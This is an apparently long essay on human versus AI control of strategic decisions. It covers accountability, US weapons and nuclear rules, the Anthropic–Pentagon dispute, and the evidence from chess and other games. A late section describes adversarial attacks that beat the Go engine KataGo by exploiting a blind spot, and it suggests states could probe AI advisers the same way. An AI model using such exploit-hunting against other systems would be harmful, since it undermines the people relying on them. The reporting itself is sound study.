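One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors. Elish points to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then returned control to them when the speed readings failed.

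The criminal case over an Uber test car in Arizona followed the same pattern. In 2018 the car was driving itself when it killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The driver had been watching a phone, so the charge had some basis, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert while almost nothing happened.

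Elish's cases show how blame can fall on the wrong person, though they are too few to show how often it does. They also concern operators in cockpits and control rooms. In the convoy crisis, the closest equivalent would be an analyst who forwarded the forecast or an officer who clicked "approve", and ministers would have an interest in blaming either one. The accountability argument therefore requires that the person who answers for the decision be the one who had the authority to make it and the means to decide otherwise.

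### Answering to the people affected

In September 2026 Schwarz returned to the subject in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, arguing that a large literature on the responsibility gap hasn't closed it in any way that takes wider moral responsibility seriously. Militaries and their advisers have concentrated on "responsible AI", which largely means designing systems that comply with the law of war, although lawful acts can still be wrong. Schwarz goes back to the Latin root of "responsibility", which implies pledging something in return, and so answering to somebody who addresses you. On this account, people affected by force must count as humans to whom others answer, and treating them as data points destroys that relationship.

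The strongest reason for thinking that a machine can't fill the role, even if it explains itself well, is that it can't give the families the acknowledgement they want. Among other things, they want a minister who could have lost a son or daughter in the same way to acknowledge that these deaths were a grave matter. A chatbot can produce the words, but it could not have suffered such a loss.

Schwarz's standard is also very hard for people to meet. Voters can remove the government that sent the convoy. The sailors on the rival's patrol boats are as affected as anybody, but neither they nor a fisherman on the far shore can remove it. Human control of strategy makes leaders accountable to only some of the people a decision affects, and usually to those on the winning side first. Schwarz would also have governments ask whether their current actions are likely to lead to a more violent future.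 That question is partly about outcomes, where a good machine might do better than a bad cabinet.

After programs beat professional players at StarCraft II and Dota 2, Phanish Puranam suggested in INSEAD's *Why AI’s Video Game Supremacy Matters for Managers* (2019) that the ultimate advantage of a human decision may be that people accept it "because of its human origins". If so, a company might keep a human chief executive for the same reason a court keeps a human judge, so that the losing side accepts the decision.

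Puranam offers this as a possibility, without experimental evidence. It is a weaker basis for human control than accountability, because acceptance can change. People who think their officials are corrupt may prefer a machine, and people may also accept a human decision that nobody has to justify.

### Signing without judging

A minister who signs a recommendation without reading it is accountable in the ordinary sense, because parliament can summon the minister and voters can remove the government. If accountability requires only a signature, a machine could make every strategic decision and a person would still be accountable for each one.

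The usual reply is that signing a decision doesn't explain it. Someone who can tell the families only that "the system recommended it" hasn't met the obligation to explain, because that gives the source of the advice, not the reason an open strait was worth the risk to forty lives. Courts have sometimes taken this view of company directors. In 1980 the board of Trans Union, an American railcar-leasing company, agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting and a twenty-minute talk by its chief executive, without reading the merger agreement. The price was well above the market price, yet in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent for not informing themselves before deciding. But in 1986 Delaware allowed companies to protect their directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness, and many did.

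The threat of sanctions can make people judge before they sign, but it works less well as the machine improves. Say that checking a recommendation properly costs a minister 2 units of time and trouble, that a check finds half of all errors, and that an undetected error costs the minister 100. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, checking saves the minister an expected

0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5

which is worth the effort. If the system improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, checking saves

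0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1

and a minister who cares only about the penalty will sign without reading. To restore the incentive, parliament would have to more than double the penalty. A conscientious minister may read the papers anyway, and real ministers also defer to machines for reasons that have nothing to do with penalties. Still, a system of accountability that relies on the signer's self-interest will secure the signature long after it has stopped securing the judgement.

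### Organisations that answer for decisions nobody made

Companies pay fines and governments pay compensation for decisions that no individual made. A policy may emerge from forty meetings in which each person changed a paragraph. Political theorists call the difficulty of holding any one person responsible in such cases the problem of many hands. If organisations can answer for that kind of decision, perhaps they can answer for a machine's decision too, since to outsiders the machine is one more part of the organisation.

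Strategic decisions lend this objection some support, because individual leaders often face few consequences for them. Britain's Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war opened in 2009 and reported in 2016, nine years after Tony Blair had left office as prime minister. It found that the government had presented judgements about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. Blair accepted responsibility, but no court or parliament penalised him. Anyone who argues for human strategists on grounds of accountability has to admit that it is often late and mild.

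But the inquiry did obtain explanations. Blair gave evidence in public twice, and officials described what they had believed and why they hadn't objected. If a machine had made the decision, investigators would have had a log of its inputs and outputs. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns against confusing this traceability with accountability. A log can show which report raised the forecast by ten points, but it can't defend the decision or be persuaded that the decision was wrong.

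Organisations can answer for a decision because the people in them can do these things. A fine on a company also works through people, such as shareholders who lose money and replace the board. So the objection shows that accountability doesn't require every decision to have a single author, but not that an organisation could answer for a strategy that no one in it any longer understood.

### The price of a worse decision

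Suppose a human cabinet would blunder into a fatal clash in 10 out of 100 crises and a machine in 6, with 200 deaths in each clash. Over those 100 crises, keeping the cabinet in charge would lead to 800 more deaths. One might reasonably ask how the cabinet's accountability helps the people who die as a result.

Governments have already accepted this objection in some settings. Freedman told the Lords committee that Israel's Iron Dome works out in seconds which incoming rockets to intercept, and that a human would decide too late. Protecting the residents of a town matters more than having an officer answer for each interception. Freedman drew the line at deciding what to attack and why, and said people shouldn't take such bold decisions "on the say-so of a computer". An attack differs from an interception partly because it begins something instead of responding to it, and partly because there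 is usually time for a person to think.

Real crises are too rare to establish the figures in the example, so a government that handed strategic decisions to a machine would be giving up a known form of accountability for an uncertain gain in lives. A cabinet can also keep the decision and take the machine's advice, and this leads to more deaths only when the cabinet wrongly overrules the machine. But if somebody did prove that the machine had a large and lasting advantage, "I was elected" would be a poor answer to the 800. Most people accept some loss of quality in decisions to keep elected governments in place of unelected experts, but few would accept an unlimited loss.

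The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that we should welcome some responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic, in that every option wrongs somebody and no reasoning removes the wrong. People can cope by pretending that the choice isn't tragic, handing it to somebody else, or taking responsibility themselves, but Danaher thinks each has drawbacks. Whoever takes responsibility may feel guilty for life, and others may punish them for an outcome they couldn't have avoided. Delegating such a choice to a machine can spare people some of this.

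Danaher's argument seems most persuasive for choices that recur and that somebody has to make, such as which of two patients gets the last bed in intensive care. A hospital can debate the rule in public beforehand, and sparing the doctor on duty the burden of choosing does not harm the patients. Going to war is different because a government can usually decline, and the prospect of lifelong guilt may be one reason leaders do. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* also starts from the view that every option open to a leader in war causes harm that leaves a "moral residue", but it proposes preserving responsible command judgement. The two positions are compatible, because Danaher claims only that some responsibility gaps are welcome, and a decision about a convoy that risks war seems a bad place for one.

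### Rules on weapons

A rule can require only human presence, meaning that a person must hold the office, approve the act or be able to stop it. It can also require human judgement, meaning that the person must weigh what is at stake. An inspector can check presence from the record, but can seldom tell from it whether that person weighed what was at stake.

The best-known military rule is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the definition quoted in DefenseScoop (2023), an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before development,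 and three must do so again before the armed forces receive them. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

The directive is looser than its famous phrase suggests. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive also doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that human judgement meant human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and didn't require manual control of it. A commander could therefore exercise the required judgement hours before the weapon picks its target. The directive also applies only to weapons, so it wouldn't cover an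 AI that advised a cabinet to send a convoy.

The directive's future is uncertain. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell in early September, but as of early December the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version. The memorandum doesn't use the phrase "human judgment". It emphasises the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of "individuals", and keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for obligations on surveillance, bias and civil liberties.

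Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed update might cut testing or curtail commanders' ability to exercise judgement, and asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. The Senate Armed Services Committee moved to put the directive's phrase into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's June draft of the annual defence bill would also require ways to supervise and stop these systems, and records of how they select targets. Those provisions would make human presence easier to verify. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the draft still doesn't specify what human judgement would look like.

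The Pentagon is buying more autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new headquarters for drone warfare should begin operating by October 2027 under a four-star commander. That one officer will then answer for a very large number of machines.

Allies describe the human role differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Oversight might mean only that somebody is watching, which requires less of the person than judgement does.

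### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over who may set such limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

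Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in March. In late August, she ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). But Anthropic was also fighting a designation under a different statute in another court, and after the ruling a senior Pentagon official insisted that the company was still a designated supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

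The court decided whether the government may punish a company for disagreeing with it, not whether a machine may kill without a human decision. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* summarises both sides' arguments. Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely, which is an argument about performance and would no longer hold if the models improved enough. The Pentagon argued that private companies shouldn't dictate how the military conducts operations. This is closer to an argument about accountability, because voters can remove a president but not a company's board. A contract that bans fully autonomous weapons would keep a person in the decision, but it would also let an unelected supplier decide where human decisions are required.

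### Rules on nuclear weapons

Launching a nuclear weapon is the clearest case of a strategic decision that governments say they will keep for people. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has repeatedly urged the same. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, though several nuclear-armed states voted against it. None of these statements is legally binding or provides a way to check what a government has connected to its warning systems.

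In a related commitment, the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A person turning a key would satisfy that phrase. Guidance that accompanied Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security was stricter, barring agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. That rule seems to be gone, since Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", and the new memorandum's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

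The Senate committee's draft would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Even a complete ban on launch decisions by AI would allow AI to detect an attack, estimate its size and rank the responses. A president with a few minutes to choose might then control the decision but have very little basis for judging it.

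### Rules on companies

Company law usually requires directors to be people, and sometimes requires them to use their own judgement. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. German law requires the same for the management boards of public companies. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one natural person on each board. It also requires directors to "exercise independent judgment" and, separately, to use reasonable care, skill and diligence.

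Directors can still take advice, and Delaware law protects those who rely in good faith on officers and carefully chosen experts. The law is unsettled on whether an AI system could count as such an expert. A board would probably be safe if it questioned an AI system's plan before following it, but a board that approved the plan without reading it would look like Trans Union's.

| Rule | Standing in late 2026 | Human presence | Human judgement |
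|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 text is the latest public one; update ordered | Required for approval and use of weapons | Required at "appropriate" levels, over force only |
| Senate committee's draft | Committee approved it in June 2026 | Required, with means to supervise and stop weapons | Required but undefined; AI barred from nuclear launch decisions |
| US–China nuclear statement | Political, not binding | "Human control" of the decision | Not specified |
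| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | Statement of policy in law | "Positive human actions" | Not specified |
| Delaware company law | In force | Every director | Directors must inform themselves, though companies can limit damages |
| UK Companies Act | In force | At least one director | Required of directors |

Company law therefore requires more judgement from a director than the nuclear statements require from a president. Courts can also examine a director's decision afterwards, which makes the duty to exercise judgement enforceable.

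### An AI minister and an AI board member

Two governments have appeared to give machines formal authority anyway. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Until then Diella had been an assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. Rama promised tenders free of corruption and said Diella would take over decisions about them step by step.

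The decree that appointed Rama's government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella, so a person held the authority and the title was closer to a slogan. Choosing contractors against published criteria is also more administrative than strategic. The people who write the criteria and maintain the software have more influence than the title "minister" implies. In December 2025 prosecutors put the head of the state agency that had built Diella under house arrest in an investigation into rigged tenders.

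Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, owns large stakes in the country's oil, uranium and railway companies. In October 2025 it announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. This is closer to strategic decision-making, since the board approves the fund's long-term plans and investments. But Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors, so the legal force of the vote is doubtful. The prime minister chairs the board, and SKAI's vote would decide a question only when the other members are evenly split.

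SKAI's advice could matter more than its vote. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had given a board seat to a program called VITAL. Hong Kong law didn't recognise the program as a director, and the other members treated it as an observer, but they agreed not to invest unless its analysis supported the investment. This gave VITAL a veto without formal authority, while only the human board members could answer for the result.

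## What chess and other games show

Chess provides the longest record of what happens to skilled people after machines surpass them. Engines first caught up with the best humans. For a few years people with engines could outplay engines alone, but by the 2020s people seemed to add almost nothing. People who expect AI to take over strategic decision-making expect a similar sequence there, but whether it happens depends on which features of chess produced it.

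### From Deep Blue to the centaurs

In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the machine won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996 but lost that match 4–2. IBM then improved its endgame databases and its method of scoring positions, and hired more grandmasters to advise the programmers. By the rematch in May 1997, Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second. The next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth to take the match 3½–2½.

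In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls drawing matches with two commercial programs as late as 2003. By 2010, a $50 program for a home computer could easily beat most grandmasters. In *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Collins quotes Kasparov's summary of this history, in which a few decades of weak competition led to "a few years of struggle for supremacy" and then to permanent machine superiority. An even match between people and machines at a strategic task today may therefore be a poor guide to how long people will stay useful at it.

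Kasparov had also wondered whether people and engines might play better together, in pairings that players later called centaurs. In 1998 he and Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, played a match in which each could consult a computer. They tied 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers a month earlier. Two short matches are weak evidence, but the engines apparently removed much of Kasparov's advantage, since neither player was now likely to miss a tactic.

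The most famous centaur victory came in 2005, in an online "freestyle" tournament that people and machines could enter in any combination. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers, beating teams of strong grandmasters. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their US ratings as 1685 and 1398, which is ordinary club level. Two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors and special chess hardware, were eliminated before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

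In a passage reproduced in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*, Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

This conclusion rests on one tournament. Nobody tested whether the grandmasters would have won with the amateurs' process, so "better process" partly means whatever the winners did. The result does suggest that people could still add something in 2005. Two years later the contest was closer. Mission Control, a 32-processor machine playing on its own, came first in a qualifying event with 112 participants (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came sixth in the final about a week later, and two strong players, Vasik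 and Iweta Rajlich, won the title as a team (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

### The same players with and without engines

*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) provides better evidence than any single tournament because it follows the same players through three kinds of chess. In conventional chess, people play unaided. In centaur chess, they may consult an engine at any point. In engine chess, the engine makes every move, and people only select the engine, adjust its settings and prepare its databases.

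Krakowski and colleagues collected every official centaur and engine tournament held up to 2017, identified the players behind the aliases, and added those players' conventional games since 2000. The sample covers 112 players from 39 national federations and 3,281 tournaments. The players' ratings averaged just over 1,800, about the average for all players with an international rating, while their engines averaged 3,155. Each player also had a second rating for skill at working with engines, based on earlier results in centaur or engine tournaments.

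The table shows how the two kinds of skill relate to results. A positive number in a "winning" row means that more skill goes with better odds of winning rather than drawing, and a negative number in a "losing" row means that it goes with lower odds of losing rather than drawing. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were none, so a smaller p-value is stronger evidence of an effect.

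| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Chess rating and winning | 0.0048 (p < 0.001) | 0.0001 (p = 0.80) | −0.0208 (p = 0.60) |
| Chess rating and losing | −0.0040 (p < 0.001) | −0.0009 (p = 0.04) | −0.0273 (p = 0.78) |
| Skill with engines and winning | – | 0.0216 (p < 0.001) | 0.0366 (p = 0.76) |
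| Skill with engines and losing | – | −0.0084 (p = 0.15) | −0.4232 (p = 0.04) |

In conventional chess, an extra 100 rating points multiplied the odds of winning rather than drawing by about 1.6 (e^0.48). In centaur chess, the same 100 points multiplied those odds by about 1.01, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The only remaining benefit of a higher chess rating was a slight protection against losing. The engines' own ratings didn't explain results either. Several of the best engines were free and others cost about $60, so players could gain little advantage from an engine their opponents could also download.

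Skill at working with engines did matter. A player one standard deviation better at centaur chess (about 20 points on this second rating) was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. This skill had no detectable connection with ordinary chess skill in centaur chess, and a possibly negative one in engine chess (p = 0.06). Krakowski and colleagues found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten of these winners had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, with an average of 1,994, just below the 2,000 required for "expert" level in US chess.

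The centaur result is more robust than the engine result, which comes from 122 games and is not statistically significant in the 74 games where the engines' ratings are known. Using past results to measure the skill that explains later results is somewhat circular, so Krakowski and colleagues also tried counting the engines a player had used before. Players who had used more engines also lost fewer centaur games. Strong players may have left the new formats once their strength stopped helping them, but the centaur findings held in the first few years, when the average entrant was still rated above 2,400.

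It is still unclear what the successful players did. Krakowski and colleagues searched player forums and tournament reports but found no account of exactly how people add value in engine chess, perhaps because players keep their settings secret.

The study partly supports the argument that people become more valuable when machines make prediction easier. People kept a role, but often different people filled it. If war or business followed this pattern, the officers best at directing an AI planner might be poor planners themselves, and promoting the best traditional strategists would select for the wrong skill. Krakowski and colleagues doubt that the replacement would be as complete in business, where goals conflict and knowledge of a particular field keeps some of its value. Their data also stop in 2017, just before engines with neural networks became widely available.

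### Correspondence chess and the rise of draws

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, which they once sent by post and now enter on a server. Their international federation, the ICCF, allows engines, so a serious game is now played between two centaurs, or human-engine teams. Figures from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) cover the world championship finals from the first to the 32nd.

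| Final | Years | Games counted | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 22 | 25.9% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 43 | 35.8% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 105 | 71 | 67.6% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 136 | 112 | 82.4% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |
| 34th | 2024– | about 57 by August 2026 | all | 100% |

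Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd title with two more wins than losses (+2). Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, admits to "considerable fortune", since one of the wins came from a clerical error. Seventeen games in the final had a winner, but the last-placed player lost 13 of them, so the other sixteen players had only four decisive games among themselves. A US Chess forum user checked a couple of those 13 losses with an engine and found the final positions even, so the player may have lost for reasons unrelated to the positions.

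Aleksandr Dronov, who had won the title three times, died during the next final. According to Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, the only ten wins in the event resulted from his death, and the other 126 games were draws. The ten players with a win over Dronov shared the championship. The other six had drawn all their games, including the one against Dronov, and so finished half a point behind.

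The 34th final is heading the same way. Tani (2026) writes in the following year's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of the games had finished by late August, "unfortunately all in draws!" The federation had wanted 17 players for this final but found only 15 who were qualified and willing.

In a discussion called *ELO rating* on the chess site Lichess, one player says that people are no longer a competitive factor in high-level engine play. That may be true, but draws alone don't prove it. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote in the late nineteenth century that proper play by both sides ought to lead to a draw. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that three-quarters of the games in his own 1886 title match had a winner, because players then made far more mistakes. If Steinitz was right, two centaurs that never make a losing mistake will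 always draw, however much their humans contribute.

Both sides in a correspondence game also have a human, so whatever people add may cancel out. Suppose that an engine alone would make a losing mistake in one game out of 200, and that human help halves this to one in 400. In a final of 136 games, every game would be a draw about 51% of the time if both sides were centaurs (humans working with engines), and about 26% of the time if both were unaided engines. A single final in which every game was drawn would therefore be only weak evidence that human help had halved the number of losing mistakes.

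Engine tournaments have the same problem. Posters in the Lichess discussion explain that engines of different strength mostly draw from balanced positions. To find the better engine, organisers therefore start games from carefully chosen lopsided openings and have each engine play both sides. A similar test could compare engines alone with centaurs. One poster suggested entering the ICCF's events and playing whatever the engine Stockfish recommended after three minutes, but didn't know anybody willing to make the effort.

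Edwards describes what humans might still contribute. In the 32nd final, against Sergey Osipov, Edwards saw a four-step plan that depended on luring one of Black's pawns forward. Getting the pawn to the square needed for the second step took dozens of moves. Edwards believed the next step was also possible, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw in that case. Edwards tried something else and the game was drawn. Edwards thinks the plan was beyond the engines' horizon. That may be right, but the plan never won a game, so the result doesn't show that it was sound.

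Human players can also make play worse by overruling the engine. The Lichess posters argue over a qualifying game that a correspondence player lost after a blunder even a weak engine would have spotted at once. One poster took this as a sign that engines can still improve, and another replied that the player had simply overruled the engine. So people probably add very little at the top of correspondence chess, and nobody has measured whether they add anything.

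### Why people still play

Chess has nevertheless become more popular since 1997. Organisers of ordinary tournaments ban engines during play, and spectators want to watch people. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player in history, still draws the fans, even though Stockfish is clearly stronger. TechSpot puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above Carlsen's peak, although the two ratings come from separate lists.

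Engines have changed the human game all the same. Masters prepare with them and may play the first 10 or 20 moves from memory. In the 2018 world championship, all 12 slow games between Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana were draws. Players have responded in two ways:

- Some changed the format. Carlsen gave up defending the world title and began to promote freestyle chess, in which a random arrangement of the pieces at the start makes most memorised openings useless. (It has nothing to do with the freestyle tournaments of 2005, where the freedom was to use computers.)
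- Others look for moves that engines consider slightly inferior but that human opponents haven't studied. In a 2024 tournament, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu won after playing a reply that the commentator Peter Leko had not seen in 25 years.

Correspondence players could also change their rules, and their federation considered a new tiebreak in 2023. Even without one, entries for the preliminary rounds of its world championship rose by almost 23% in 2026.

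Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, has cited the popularity of human chess to argue that AI will remain a tool, because people care about what other people do. *Autonomy in chess vs markets* (2024) replies that chess is entertainment, where success depends on pleasing the audience. Engines in a tournament may play much better chess than Magnus Carlsen without drawing away his spectators. But if every company labelling data for AI training employed human supervisors, who added 10% to its costs, a company that dropped them and produced equally good labels could charge less. It would grow even if most customers boycotted it at first.

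The example assumes that quality stays the same and that buyers can check it for nothing, which is far from true of strategy, but the difference it points to still matters. A chess player who openly uses an engine forfeits the game, and one who does so secretly has to evade organisers who can impose a ban. Two states at war have no organiser to stop either from using a better AI adviser. Chess shows that people can preserve a human contest when everyone involved wants one and somebody can enforce the rule, but it gives no reason to expect the same where a competitor gains by leaving the arrangement.

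People have not become worse at chess either. Bilalic, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that the quality of those decisions mostly improved steadily over four decades, whatever the players' age. Only the youngest top players showed the jump that the researchers had expected when powerful home computers arrived in the late 1990s. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had made no significant difference to the best players by the end of the study.

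Gaessler and Piezunka, in *Training with AI*, provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. They studied 1.6 million games by more than 50,000 players between 1970 and 2000, using the staggered arrival of chess computers, which reached Western Europe from 1977 but spread in the Soviet Union only after 1989. Players improved when the computers became available to them, but only if they were weaker than the models then on sale. Those with few human opponents nearby gained more. But players with access to computers became worse at punishing an opponent's blunders, since computers don't have lapses of concentration and so give no practice at exploiting them.

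These players trained with machines, but the rules required them to make every decision in a game themselves, unlike an official who lets a system draft each plan. The loss of skill at exploiting blunders also matters for strategy, because a government that rehearses a crisis against a flawless simulated rival may be badly prepared for a confused one.

### Games that are less like chess

Chess is unusually tidy because both players see the whole board, they take turns, luck plays no part, and neither has to talk to the other. Since 2016, programs have also done well at games that lack one or more of these features.

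| Game and program | What it relaxes, compared with chess | Result | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go: AlphaGo, 2016 | Far more possible positions, and no simple count of pieces to show who is ahead | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Two players, open board, known rules, a clear winner |
| Poker: Libratus, 2017 | Hidden cards, luck and bluffing | Beat four professionals over 120,000 hands | Known deck, known bets, chips as the score |
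| Poker: Pluribus, 2019 | The same, with six players | Beat professionals over 10,000 hands | As above |
| StarCraft II: AlphaStar, 2019 | Hidden map, no turns, thousands of small actions | Ranked above 99.8% of active players | Known units and maps, a clear winner |
| Diplomacy: Cicero, 2022 | Seven players who negotiate in ordinary language and may break promises | Top 10% of those who played more than one game | Seven known players, legal moves, territory as the score |
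| Stratego: Ataraxos, 2025 | Each side hides the identity of all its pieces | Beat a four-time world champion 15–1, with four draws | Two players, known pieces and rules, a clear winner |

AlphaGo's best-known move was the 37th of the second game. The program had been trained on human games, and it estimated that a human would play there about one time in 10,000. Commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move and copy the idea. The move was an early counterexample to the claim that machines can only extend old patterns.

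AlphaGo's move was also as baffling as the advice Hill and Blair expect commanders to receive, but everyone knew the result within hours. A human could find unexpected moves too. In the fourth game Lee played one that was just as unlikely, AlphaGo responded badly, and Lee won.

Cicero is the closest of these programs to a diplomat. It played 40 games online and scored more than twice the human average. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjorn and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen further games and examined the messages. Cicero consistently outplayed people, mainly by choosing better moves, but it had more trouble than they did with deception and persuasion. A machine may therefore win a negotiation game without being especially good at negotiating, if it can calculate from the board which alliances are worth having.

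Each result makes it harder to name a feature of strategy that machines can't handle. Programs have managed hidden information, bluffing, several rivals and spoken promises at least moderately well, though all of these had been proposed as candidates. But the successes came one game at a time. AlphaStar can't play Diplomacy, and it needed a huge number of practice games to learn StarCraft. All the games also had agreed scoring and a fixed set of moves. A Diplomacy player can betray an ally but can't add an eighth country or dispute the map, so these games don't test how a program would handle contested rules.

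### An odd way to beat a superhuman program

Even in a game with fixed rules, a program that beats every champion may lose to a much weaker player who exploits a flaw in its play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, without playing Go well itself. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until the ring was lost.

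People could learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, used it to win 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help during play. It also worked against other leading Go programs. KataGo's developers responded by training the engine on such positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), a follow-up by Tseng and colleagues, tested three kinds of defence and found that newly trained attackers could still beat all three.

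This weakens the idea that rock-paper-scissors cycles stop mattering among the strongest players. Czarnecki and colleagues found that such cycles become rarer at that level, but an opponent searching for a weakness may need only one. Rivals in a crisis have strong reason to search. If a government's adviser ran on a model that anyone could download or steal, a hostile state could rehearse against it millions of times, looking for a diplomatic weakness of the same kind. It couldn't rehearse against a cabinet that way, although spies and newspapers can find a cabinet's weaknesses too.

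A Go player of modest ability who knew about the ring could have warned KataGo's side in time. The same player would have added nothing in ordinary games, so a count of results would have made them look useless. Human checking may be most useful against rare failures that someone has provoked on purpose. A record like that of correspondence chess would not reveal this value, because nobody is known to be attacking the engines there in this way. But the person has to recognise the failure, and experts had studied KataGo's games for years without finding this one.

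### Playing without a knight or a queen

In normal chess, the two sides start with equal forces, so any difference between them comes from skill. In handicap games, which players call "odds" games, the stronger player starts without one of their pieces. These games give a rough measure of how much material superior skill is worth.

In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon won 5–1 against the engine Komodo, which started each of the six games without a knight. Gwern's *'AI chess' directory* lists the result among other experiments with computer chess. Under the Elo formula, a player rated about 280 points above an opponent would be expected to score 5–1. The missing knight therefore more than cancelled Komodo's advantage, which would have won it nearly every game with equal forces. Six games give only a rough estimate of the rating gap, but it is clear that the handicap favoured Smerdon.

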